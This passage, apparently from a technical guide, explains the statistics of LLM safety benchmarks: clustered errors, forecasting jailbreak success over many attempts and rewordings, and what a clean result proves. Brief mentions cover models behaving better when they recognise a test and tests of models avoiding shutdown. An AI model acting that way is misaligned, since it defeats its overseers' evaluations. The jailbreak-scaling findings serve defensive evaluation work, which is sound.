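A developer may want to know only how a model does on one set of prompts, for instance to check whether an update made it worse. A repeat of the test would use the same prompts, so the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty and the τ²/K term drops out. With ten responses per prompt in C, the standard error falls from 0.42 to 0.30 percentage points. In B it falls to zero, because every repeat gives exactly 1%.

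*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where a tester draws M prompts at random from a benchmark of N and makes a claim about all N. The between-prompt term is then multiplied by 1 − M/N, so it halves if the tester uses half of the prompts and is zero if the tester uses all of them.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls the two targets "benchmark" and "generalized" accuracy, and notes that evaluators who report a plain average may not make clear which one they mean. The same average can have a standard error of zero for one target and one percentage point for the other, so an error bar is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the target.

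### Pooled and clustered errors

If one response to a prompt is harmful, other responses to the same prompt are more likely to be harmful too. Fifty responses to one prompt therefore contain less information about a population of prompts than one response to each of 50 prompts. A common mistake is to treat all K × n responses as independent draws and put the total count into a binomial formula, which gives an interval that is too narrow for a claim about the population.

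Suppose a tester draws 50 responses to each of 100 prompts. Eighty prompts produce no harmful responses, 15 produce two each, four produce 15 each, and one produces 45. The total is 135 harmful responses out of 5,000, or 2.7%.

| Calculation | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 prompts only | 0.18 | 2.4% to 3.0% |
| All responses pooled | 0.23 | 2.3% to 3.1% |
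| Clustered by prompt | 1.06 | 0.6% to 4.8% |

The pooled interval is slightly too wide for the tested prompts and far too narrow for the population. A third of the harmful responses came from one prompt. If the tester had not drawn that prompt, the mean would have been 1.8%, well outside the pooled interval.

Clustered standard errors allow for this dependence. The idea is to add up the deviations from the overall mean within each prompt *before* squaring them, so that harmful responses to the same prompt reinforce one another. With the same number of responses for every prompt, the formula reduces to

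standard error = √(sum of (p̂ᵢ − mean)²)/K

Each prompt counts as a single observation, however many responses it has. In the example, the squared deviations add up to 1.12, and √1.12/100 gives the 1.06 percentage points in the table.

Miller recommends clustering standard errors by passage when a test asks several questions about the same passage. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a cluster are.

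Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering on whatever unit was drawn at random. In a safety benchmark, that unit may be larger than a prompt. If a tester combines 20 harmful requests with 15 jailbreak templates, the 300 prompts contain only 20 independent requests, so all 15 versions of a request belong in one cluster.

Clustered errors still rely on the normal approximation, which works badly when harm is rare. If 1% of the prompts in a population always fail and the rest never do, 37% of tests with 100 prompts contain no failing prompt. In those tests, the clustered error is zero, so the interval has zero width. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean in only 63% of tests.

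A simple way to avoid this is to keep just one response from each independently drawn prompt. Those K responses are independent, and each is harmful with a probability equal to the population mean, so a Clopper-Pearson interval is valid however p varies between prompts. But the interval ignores the other responses, so it can be much wider than necessary when most of the uncertainty comes from sampling responses.

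### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model uses all the responses without treating them as independent. It assumes that each prompt's p comes from a shared distribution, usually a Beta(a, b), and that each prompt's count of harmful responses is binomial given its p. The data from all the prompts determine a and b, and the population mean of p is a/(a + b).

For the 100 prompts above, choosing a and b to match the mean and the spread of the results gives roughly a = 0.037 and b = 1.35. Most of this distribution lies very close to zero, with a long tail of prompts that fail often. The estimate for a prompt with no harmful response in 50 samples is 0.07%.

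Giving every prompt its own uniform prior raises the benchmark mean from the observed 2.7% to 4.5%, with each clean prompt assigned an estimated p of 1/52, or 1.9%. The prior adds one imaginary harmful response per prompt, or 100 in all, compared with 135 real ones. A prior that does little harm to the estimate for a single prompt can therefore substantially bias an average over many prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model of this kind on simulated clusters of questions. In small tests, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals missed the true mean too often. Only the hierarchical model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size, but the simulation favoured them because the data came from the same kind of model. Real harm probabilities may not follow a Beta distribution, particularly if a few prompts always fail for a separate reason, such as a topic that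 the safety training left out.

Sampling more responses per prompt soon does little to improve the fit. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 prompts with a = 0.4 and b = 4, and found that the estimates of a and b varied almost as much with 1,000 responses per prompt as with 50. With 50 responses per prompt, most of the uncertainty already comes from the limited number of prompts.

Hierarchical models can also include features of the prompts, such as topic or language. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use hierarchical models to split the variance of benchmark results into its sources and to estimate how difficult each question is. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on agent tasks, hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four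 times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

### Counting prompts above a threshold

Sampling noise can push the measured rates of many prompts over a threshold. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have p = 0.5%, and the tester draws 100 responses to each and counts the prompts with a measured rate above 1%. About 90 prompts will have two or more harmful responses and so appear to exceed the threshold, although none does. With 1,000 responses per prompt, about 13 prompts would still appear to exceed it.

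Kher and colleagues instead calculate, for each prompt, the probability that its p is on the wrong side of the threshold, given the data and a prior. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of such prompts. Their method then samples the next response for the prompt where it should most reduce the uncertainty about this number, so it samples few responses for prompts that are clearly safe or unsafe.

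On two benchmarks of agent tasks, this saved 43% to 44% of the samples on average. On JailbreakBench, it saved almost nothing when the threshold was a refusal rate of 95%, because the model refused nearly every request about that often or more, and it took many samples to confirm that each request met the threshold. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84%. Safety testers often want thresholds far stricter than 95%, where adaptive sampling will probably help least.

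### Why the worst measured prompt looks worse than it is

The largest of many estimates is too high on average, even if each one is unbiased. The largest p̂ is at least as high as the estimate for the prompt that really is the worst, which is right on average, and it is higher whenever another prompt gets a larger estimate by chance.

Suppose 300 prompts all have p = 1% and the tester draws 100 responses to each. The highest number of harmful responses to any one prompt will usually be 4, 5 or 6, and the largest estimate averages 4.8%. For a prompt with 5 harmful responses, the ordinary 95% confidence interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which excludes the true value. The interval would be valid for a prompt chosen in advance, but the tester chose this one because of its high count.

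To avoid this bias, the tester can draw new samples from the selected prompt and estimate its p from those alone. In 1,000 new responses, the tester would expect about ten harmful ones, which gives an estimate near 1%. These responses cost $27 at 2.7 cents each. Including the first 100 responses in the count would bring back some of the bias.

The new estimate is unbiased for the selected prompt, but it can underestimate the benchmark's maximum because another prompt may have a higher p. Resampling the ten or twenty prompts with the highest initial estimates makes the tester less likely to miss the worst one. If the tester then reports the highest of the new estimates, a little upward bias returns, which a third round of sampling on that prompt removes.

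The tester can still put limits on the maximum without new samples. The largest of the 300 one-sided upper limits is a valid 95% upper bound, with no correction for the number of prompts, because it can't be lower than the limit for the prompt with the highest true probability. In the example it would be about 10%, which is very loose. A lower bound does need the Bonferroni correction, because one prompt with a high count by chance is enough to make it too high. If the highest count among the 300 prompts is 5 harmful responses in 100, the corrected lower limit is about 0.5%, compared with 2.0% for a single prompt chosen in advance.

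## Forecasting harm at more attempts and more prompts

A test with 100 responses to each of 300 prompts covers far less than a model faces after release, when attackers may repeat one request thousands of times and users will send millions of prompts that the test didn't include. To forecast harm from more attempts at the same prompts, a tester has to estimate how many of those prompts have a p too small to show up in the test. Forecasting harm from more prompts requires an estimate of how high p gets among untested prompts, assuming that they come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

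### Extending the any-of-k rate

With n responses per prompt, the unbiased formula for the any-of-k rate works only up to k = n. Estimating the rate for larger k requires an assumption about how p varies between prompts. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution (they write α and β), as in the hierarchical models described earlier. They call their method SABER and offer it as a free software package.

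Under this assumption, the probability that a random prompt gives x harmful responses in n is

P(x) = C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x)/B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for a whole number m, Γ(m) = (m − 1)!). This formula gives the beta-binomial distribution. SABER chooses the a and b that maximize the product of these probabilities over all the prompts. Observing no harmful responses to a prompt is then evidence that its p is small, but not that it is zero.

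The forecast follows from the fitted distribution. A prompt with harm probability p holds out for k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)ᵏ only adds k to its second exponent, so the average over all prompts is

share holding out = B(a, b + k)/B(a, b) = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + k)]

For large k, Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k) is close to k^(−a), which gives

any-of-k rate ≈ 1 − Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × k^(−a)

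The share of prompts that hold out therefore falls as a power of k, and a larger a means a faster fall. (Feng and colleagues describe this the wrong way round in one passage, but their formulas agree with it.)

The version that worked best in most of their tests avoids b altogether. Dividing the formula at k by the same formula at n cancels the constant in front, so the tester can start from the rate measured at n attempts:

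any-of-k rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/k)^a

Suppose 100 attempts per prompt produce at least one harmful response for 60% of prompts, and the fitted a is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.3 = 1 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 80%

With a = 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of prompts that have produced no harmful response, so the forecast is that 90% of prompts will produce at least one within 10,000 attempts each. Solving the formula for k shows that reaching 95% would take 100 × (0.4/0.05)^(1/0.3), or about 102,000 attempts per prompt.

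### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods (ADV-LLM, Text Augmentation and Jailbreak-R1), two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. Each attempt started with a fresh output from the attack method, so p is an average over both versions of the prompt and responses. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request and tried to predict the any-of-1,000 rate from only 100 of those attempts per request.

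The average error was 1.66 percentage points. The shortcut described earlier, which puts each request's measured rate into 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ, was off by 12.04 points on average. It is less accurate because it treats every request with no harmful response in 100 attempts as one that will never produce any.

The error is small partly because the true rate was above 97% in half of the combinations, so a forecast that was also high couldn't be far off in percentage points. The share of requests that produced no harmful response in 1,000 attempts was harder to predict. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama-3.1-8B under one judge, the forecast was 3.6% and the true share was 1.3%. The largest error in the any-of-1,000 rate was 6 points, for Text Augmentation against GPT-4.1 mini. The forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and underestimating harm is the dangerous error for a safety test.

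The fitted distributions help explain the earlier reversal, in which Text Augmentation did worse than ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini with one attempt but better with 15. For ADV-LLM, a is 0.16 and b is 0.44, so the mean of p is 27%. For Text Augmentation, a is 0.37 and b is 2.14, so the mean is 15%. But the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful response falls much faster for Text Augmentation because its a is larger. The two fitted curves cross at roughly ten attempts, so a developer who ranked the attacks by one attempt would prioritize the one that succeeds less often over many attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 93% for Text Augmentation and 75% for ADV-LLM.

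An older forecasting method plots the any-of-k rate against k on logarithmic scales, for k up to n, and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. All the points come from the same samples, so their errors are related, and some points are much noisier than others. The early slope may also come mostly from prompts that fail easily, and the curve can flatten once only the resistant ones are left. In their tests, some of the lines gave impossible rates above 100%.

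Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta-binomial distribution, but they divide the samples unevenly. Each new sample goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the prompt with the fewest attempts. They do this because the any-of-k rate at large k depends almost entirely on prompts with a small p. After 1,000 attempts, it makes no difference whether a prompt's p is 25% or 75%. They tested the method on recorded attempts at maths problems, programming problems and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Their forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per prompt, though they couldn't isolate how much of the gain on these data came from the uneven sampling.

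### Prompts with p near zero

A forecast for many attempts depends on the prompts that haven't yet failed, and the test provides the least information about those. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts have p = 0.01%. With 100 samples each, there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 produces a harmful response, so the data would usually look the same as if all 40 had p = 0. But after 10,000 attempts per prompt, about 25 of the 40 would have failed if p = 0.01%, and none would have if p = 0.

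SABER addresses this by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution across prompts, so the share of prompts with p below a small value x is proportional to x^a. With a = 0.3, half as many prompts have p below 0.01% as below 0.1%. The prompts that failed during the test largely determine a, and the formula then extrapolates to the prompts that didn't. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the prompts has p = 0 and the any-of-k rate levels off at 1 − π. But the example shows that a tester with 100 samples per prompt can't distinguish prompts with p = 0 from ones with p = 0.01%.

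Feng and colleagues checked the Beta assumption with goodness-of-fit tests, and nine of the twelve combinations passed. The combination with the largest forecast error was borderline. These tests compare the fitted distribution with the observed counts, so they can't detect differences among prompts with zero counts.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing more prompts doesn't solve the problem either. With n samples per prompt, the probability of each possible count of harmful responses is the average, over prompts, of a polynomial in p of degree n. So even infinitely many prompts would determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The any-of-k rate for k > n also depends on the averages of higher powers, up to pᵏ. With n = 1, the tester learns only the mean of p and can't distinguish benchmarks A and B from the previous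 section, which had the same mean but any-of-100 rates of 63% and 1%.

To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 maths or programming problems, treating a solved problem as a harmful response. They calculated the range of possible answers for a tester who knew the exact distribution of counts at 16 or 64 attempts but assumed nothing about its shape. The last column uses the success rates from all 10,000 attempts.

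| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, range from 16 | Range from 64 | From 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem makes the ranges far narrower. But they leave out ordinary sampling error, so the ranges from a real test with about 130 problems would be much wider.

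A Beta distribution fitted to the counts at 64 attempts gave unsolved shares 6% to 43% too high for three of the four data sets. In a safety test, that error would understate the risk. For GSM8K, the fourth, the fitted share was at least 85 times too low. One GSM8K problem had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others had rates above 20%, and no Beta distribution can fit a single outlier of that kind. These results are for maths and programming, and harm probabilities may be distributed differently. But a benchmark in which one topic has much better safety training than the rest could have a similar gap in harm rates.

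Singh and Singh also give a crude bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, like the range given earlier for a single-try score. If a share q of prompts produces no harmful response in n attempts, the share that produces none in k attempts is between q^(k/n) and q. In the worked forecast, q was 40% at 100 attempts, so the any-of-1,000 rate could be anywhere from 60% to 99.99%. The forecast of 80% within this range depends on the Beta assumption. A tester can allow for the limited number of prompts by using the Clopper-Pearson limits for q in place of q.

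This changes how a tester should divide a fixed number of responses among prompts. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 responses in total, the estimate of a was most precise with about ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts. That division is best if p follows a Beta distribution. A tester who doubts that assumption should take more samples from each of fewer prompts, because only more samples per prompt can reveal that the distribution has a different shape.

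### Power laws and exponential decline

If every prompt has at least some minimum p, the share that holds out eventually falls much faster than any power of k. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a post from Harvard's Kempner Institute, derive both patterns from the distribution of the safest prompts. Let e^(−μ) be the highest probability of a safe response that any prompt in the population approaches. Assume that the share of prompts within a small fraction ε of that maximum is proportional to ε^ν. Then, for large k,

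share holding out ≈ constant × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some prompts have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. The Beta distribution is one example, with ν equal to a. If even the safest prompts have a p of 0.1%, μ is about 0.001 and the exponential factor begins to dominate at around 1,000 attempts.

Halder and colleagues measured any-of-k rates for Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench and other benchmarks. Without an attack, the curves followed a power law. When the researchers added GCG or AutoDAN attack text to the prompts, Llama-3.2-3B shifted to the exponential pattern. A stronger OpenAI model, which the post calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law under attack. The researchers conclude that the pattern depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general rule.

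The exponential factor is easy to miss in a short test. With μ = 0.001, it lowers the share of unbroken prompts by only 10% at 100 attempts, which is hard to notice on a benchmark of a few hundred prompts. By 10,000 attempts, it multiplies the share by 0.00005. In the worked forecast, the power law left 10% of the prompts unbroken at that point, but with a minimum p of 0.1%, practically none would remain unbroken. This could be one reason why SABER's forecasts were more often too low than too high, although Feng and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

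For a fixed set of prompts that all have a p above zero, the decline eventually becomes exponential, because the smallest p comes to determine its rate. A power law can describe only the range before that, and the tester usually doesn't know where that range ends.

### The worst of many new prompts

Forecasts for new prompts have a similar problem at the high end of the distribution of p. A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a type of prompt that occurs once in 100,000, but a product with 100,000 users a day will receive at least one such prompt a day on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how high p gets among these prompts by extending the trend in the highest values from the test.

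Their Gumbel-tail method first converts each prompt's p, which they call its elicitation probability, into an elicitation score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast can never turn into a probability above 1. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues assume, the share of prompts above a score s falls exponentially as s increases. Its logarithm is then a straight line:

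ln(share of prompts with a score above s) = c − d × s

The method fits c and d to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the highest score corresponds to a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest to 1 in 100. To forecast the score that only one prompt in N exceeds, the tester sets the share to 1/N and solves for s:

s = (ln N + c)/d

Converting back gives p = e^(−e^(−s)).

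For example, suppose the line passes through p = 10⁻⁴ for the top 1% of prompts and p = 10⁻² for the top 0.1%. The exponent halves from −4 to −2 as the fraction of prompts shrinks tenfold, and the line implies that it halves again with each further tenfold reduction.

| Share of prompts | Value of p they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |
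| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−0.5), or 32% | Forecast |

No prompt in the test had a p much above 1%, yet the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about a third of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the value for 1 in 1,000 prompts were 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻², the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would drop from 32% to 2%.

### Errors and stand-ins

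Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results for far larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. The rival method, a log-normal model, fits a bell curve to all the elicitation scores in the test, so ordinary prompts influence the forecast as much as the worst ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

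| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of any harmful response, one per prompt (from 1,000 tested) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by far more than 50 times. The Gumbel-tail method is also more cautious than the log-normal one, since its forecast of the highest p was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast.

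Most of these results use stand-ins for p, because estimating a small p for tens of thousands of prompts by plain sampling would have taken too much compute. Jones and colleagues computed the stand-ins from the model's token probabilities. One was the probability of a single sentence containing the instructions. It can be far below p because it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The other was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's response. The main tests therefore show that the highest values of the stand-ins follow a predictable trend, but p itself may behave differently.

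A smaller test used repeated sampling. The researchers drew 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 responses per prompt for substances where few prompts had produced a harmful response, and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 0.17 in probability and 0.17 orders of magnitude. They were right about whether the highest p would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. The error in orders of magnitude isn't comparable with the main test's, which was ten times as large, because a prompt needs a p of around 1% to register at all in 100 samples.

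The method also worked for behaviour that no one was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or health advice, then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as avoiding being shut down. The method forecast the highest probability of the model choosing the bad answer under any system prompt, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no system prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. On those questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage.

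All of these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers who learn from their failures will break that assumption. Lowering the risk also doesn't necessarily make it easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies this type of forecast to AI agents' risk scores, points out that safety training may lower every score by the same factor. The tail of the score distribution then keeps its shape, and the forecast can still be too low for the worst case.

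### Forecasting for rewritten requests

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with importance-sampling estimates of p. They asked the language model Grok-3 to rewrite each of 309 StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways without attempting a jailbreak, which gave 7,725 prompts.

Small changes in wording shifted p by orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated p of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check. A version that asked for ways to "belittle" someone had a p of 0.15%. The researchers also tested 100 requests with plain sampling, drawing 100 responses to each original and 100 to its rewrite with the highest estimated p. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A forecast based on people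 repeating one exact wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when they rephrase it.

For the forecasting test, Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the prompts in an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as the deployment. They wanted the probability that at least one of N new prompts has a p above a threshold t. If F is the share of prompts with p at or below t, all N stay at or below it with probability Fᴺ, so

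P(at least one above t) = 1 − Fᴺ

They took F directly from the evaluation set. For example, if 1% of the evaluation prompts are above the threshold, the forecast chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The forecasts were close to the results in the deployment set across a range of thresholds.

This test was easier than a real deployment would be. With a random split, the chance that all 25 versions of a given request end up in the deployment set is about 0.01%, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request in the evaluation set. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split would have tested forecasts for new requests.

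The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If none of the set's roughly 2,300 prompts is above the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. By the rule of three, the true share above the threshold could still be 0.13%, in which case at least one of the 5,400 deployment prompts would almost certainly exceed it. The Gumbel-tail method can forecast beyond the evaluation set, but it assumes a shape for the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of p in this method, which would remove the need for stand-ins, but they didn't test the combination.

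### A lower limit on the time to the first unsafe response

An operator might want a forecast for a particular new prompt before sampling any responses to it. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many responses must be sampled to get the first unsafe one, a count they call the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. Their method gives each prompt a lower limit L, with the aim that T ≥ L for 90% of new prompts.

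If the responses are independent and p is known, L is the largest number for which the probability that the first L − 1 responses are all safe, (1 − p)^(L − 1), is at least 0.9. For p = 0.1%, L is 106. For a new prompt, p is unknown, so Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict T from the prompt's text, using prompts they have already sampled many times. Because these predictions may be wrong, they use a second set of prompts to correct them.

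The correction has to deal with censoring. When a medical trial ends, researchers know only that the surviving patients lived at least that long. Likewise, if a tester stops after 500 safe responses, the tester knows only that T is more than 500. Leaving out these prompts would make the model look more dangerous than it is, because they are the safest ones. Recording T as 500 would also overstate the danger.

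Censoring does no harm if the tester only needs to know whether T is below L, because sampling a prompt up to L times is enough to find out, even if no unsafe response appears. Davidov and colleagues therefore decide in advance whether to sample each calibration prompt up to a limit based on its predicted T or skip it entirely. They choose at random, with a known probability for each prompt. If a prompt had a one-in-four chance of being sampled and its first unsafe response comes before L, it counts as four misses, to make up for similar prompts that were skipped. They then pick the highest set of lower limits for which the estimated share of misses is at most 10%.

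Prompts with a high predicted T use the most budget, so the method samples them less often. Minimising the average weight for a given budget makes the sampling probability proportional to one over the square root of the limit, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs four times as many samples is half as likely to be sampled. The tester can't adjust these limits based on what the model writes, because the weights would be wrong.

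The guarantee holds however poor the predictions are, though poor predictions make the limits less informative. It also holds when successive responses depend on one another, as when an attacker adapts the prompt after each refusal. The guaranteed coverage is below the target, but the gap shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows. With 20,000 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 4, the theorem guarantees coverage of about 83% instead of 90%, at 95% confidence.

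The 90% is an average over prompts, so the limit can still be wrong for every prompt in some group. Suppose 92% of prompts never produce an unsafe response and 8% do so on the first try. Setting L = 1,000 for every prompt would satisfy the guarantee, since the limit is correct for 92% of them, but it would be wrong for all of the other 8%. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee also doesn't apply to a group chosen by its limits. An operator who removes a content filter for all prompts with a high L can't assume that 90% of those limits are correct. A tester who keeps only the prompts that produced no unsafe response has the same problem.

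Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences cut in half. Llama-3.2-1B completed the sentences, and a classifier labelled about 30 million completions as toxic or not. The calibrated limits covered close to 90% of new prompts at every budget. Without calibration, the limits were lower than they needed to be. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompt when setting the sampling limits produced invalid results at small budgets.

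The experiment provides little evidence about very rare harm. The method capped the limits below 2,400 responses, and at 90% coverage, an L of 2,400 corresponds to a p of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ would therefore get the same limit as one with p = 10⁻⁵. The calibration also applies only while new prompts resemble the old ones, so an operator would have to repeat it when users' prompts change.

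## What a benchmark result supports as a safety claim

A developer who reports few harmful responses in a test usually wants readers to conclude that the model is safe enough to use. That conclusion needs four premises besides the count itself:

1. The test had enough samples that an unacceptable rate of harm would probably have shown up.
2. The prompts represent the ones that the model will receive in use.
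3. The judge recognises harmful responses.
4. The model behaves in use as it did under test.

More samples help only with the first premise. A larger test still has the same judging errors if it uses the same judge, and the same gaps in coverage if it uses the same prompts. The fourth premise may fail if the model can recognise a test and behaves better there than in use, and no number of test samples would reveal the difference.

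Someone also has to decide what rate of harm is acceptable, since "safe enough" has no statistical meaning without a number.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, calculates how much evidence a test with no harmful responses provides. Suppose a benchmark samples one response per prompt, and its prompts are independent draws from a population with an average harm probability of 0.1%. A benchmark with 313 prompts, the size of StrongREJECT, would produce no harmful responses 73% of the time, and one with 520, the size of AdvBench, would produce none 59% of the time. Finding no harmful responses is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

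To measure the strength of the evidence, Kaur compares an unacceptable rate u with an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the first rate divided by its probability at the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − u)/(1 − u/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For 520 prompts and u = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. For a reader who thought the two rates equally likely, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 44%. For u = 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability falls to 7%.

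Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds by a chosen factor:

| Shift in the odds | u = 1% | u = 0.1% | u = 0.01% | u = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a developer needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. A developer who starts from even odds needs the bottom row to reach that threshold.

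Kaur compares u with u/2 because safety reports often claim that a rate has been halved. At u = 0.1%, it takes 1,386 clean prompts to shift the odds between these two rates twofold. It would take only 693 if the alternative were a model that never fails.

Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This follows from the formula but is easy to misread. With 520 prompts and u = 1%, both results favour the lower rate, a clean result by a factor of 14 and one failure by a factor of 7. One failure still favours the lower rate because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures. At u = 0.1%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. Whatever the value of u, a confirmed failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful response, which no clean result can rule out.

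### The rate below which no affordable benchmark helps

The same formula shows the lowest u that a given budget can address. If a tester can afford at most N independent prompts, a clean result can shift the odds by a factor F only if u is above about

2 × ln F / N

For a twofold shift and 100,000 prompts, the limit is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harm rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and instead rely on other kinds of evidence.

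The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about what a tester can afford. At the 2.7 cents per response used earlier, 100,000 responses cost only $2,700, but writing and checking that many prompts at $5 each would cost $500,000. The limit comes mainly from the supply of independent prompts. It applies only to plain sampling, since splitting can estimate rarer failures from the same number of responses.

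A stricter judge can move a type of harm above the limit. If the judge counts borderline responses as harmful, the rate goes up and fewer prompts are needed. The claim is then about borderline and harmful responses together.

### Eight benchmarks against the limit

Kaur applies these formulas to eight public test sets with up to 2,100 prompts each. This audit uses only the number of prompts in each set and assumed harm rates, so anyone can repeat it. It doesn't assess the quality of the prompts or any model's results. The table covers three of the sets, and some of its figures are calculated here from the same formulas.

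| Test set | Prompts | Clean if rate is 1% | Clean if rate is 0.1% | Clean if rate is 0.01% | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 97% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 96% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% | 0.57% |

All three are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%. Even a test with 2,100 items, the size of the largest of the eight (a version of SafetyBench), would record no harmful responses 12% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%. SafetyBench also consists of multiple-choice questions, and another of the eight, XSTest, mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests, so a good score on either is weak evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers.

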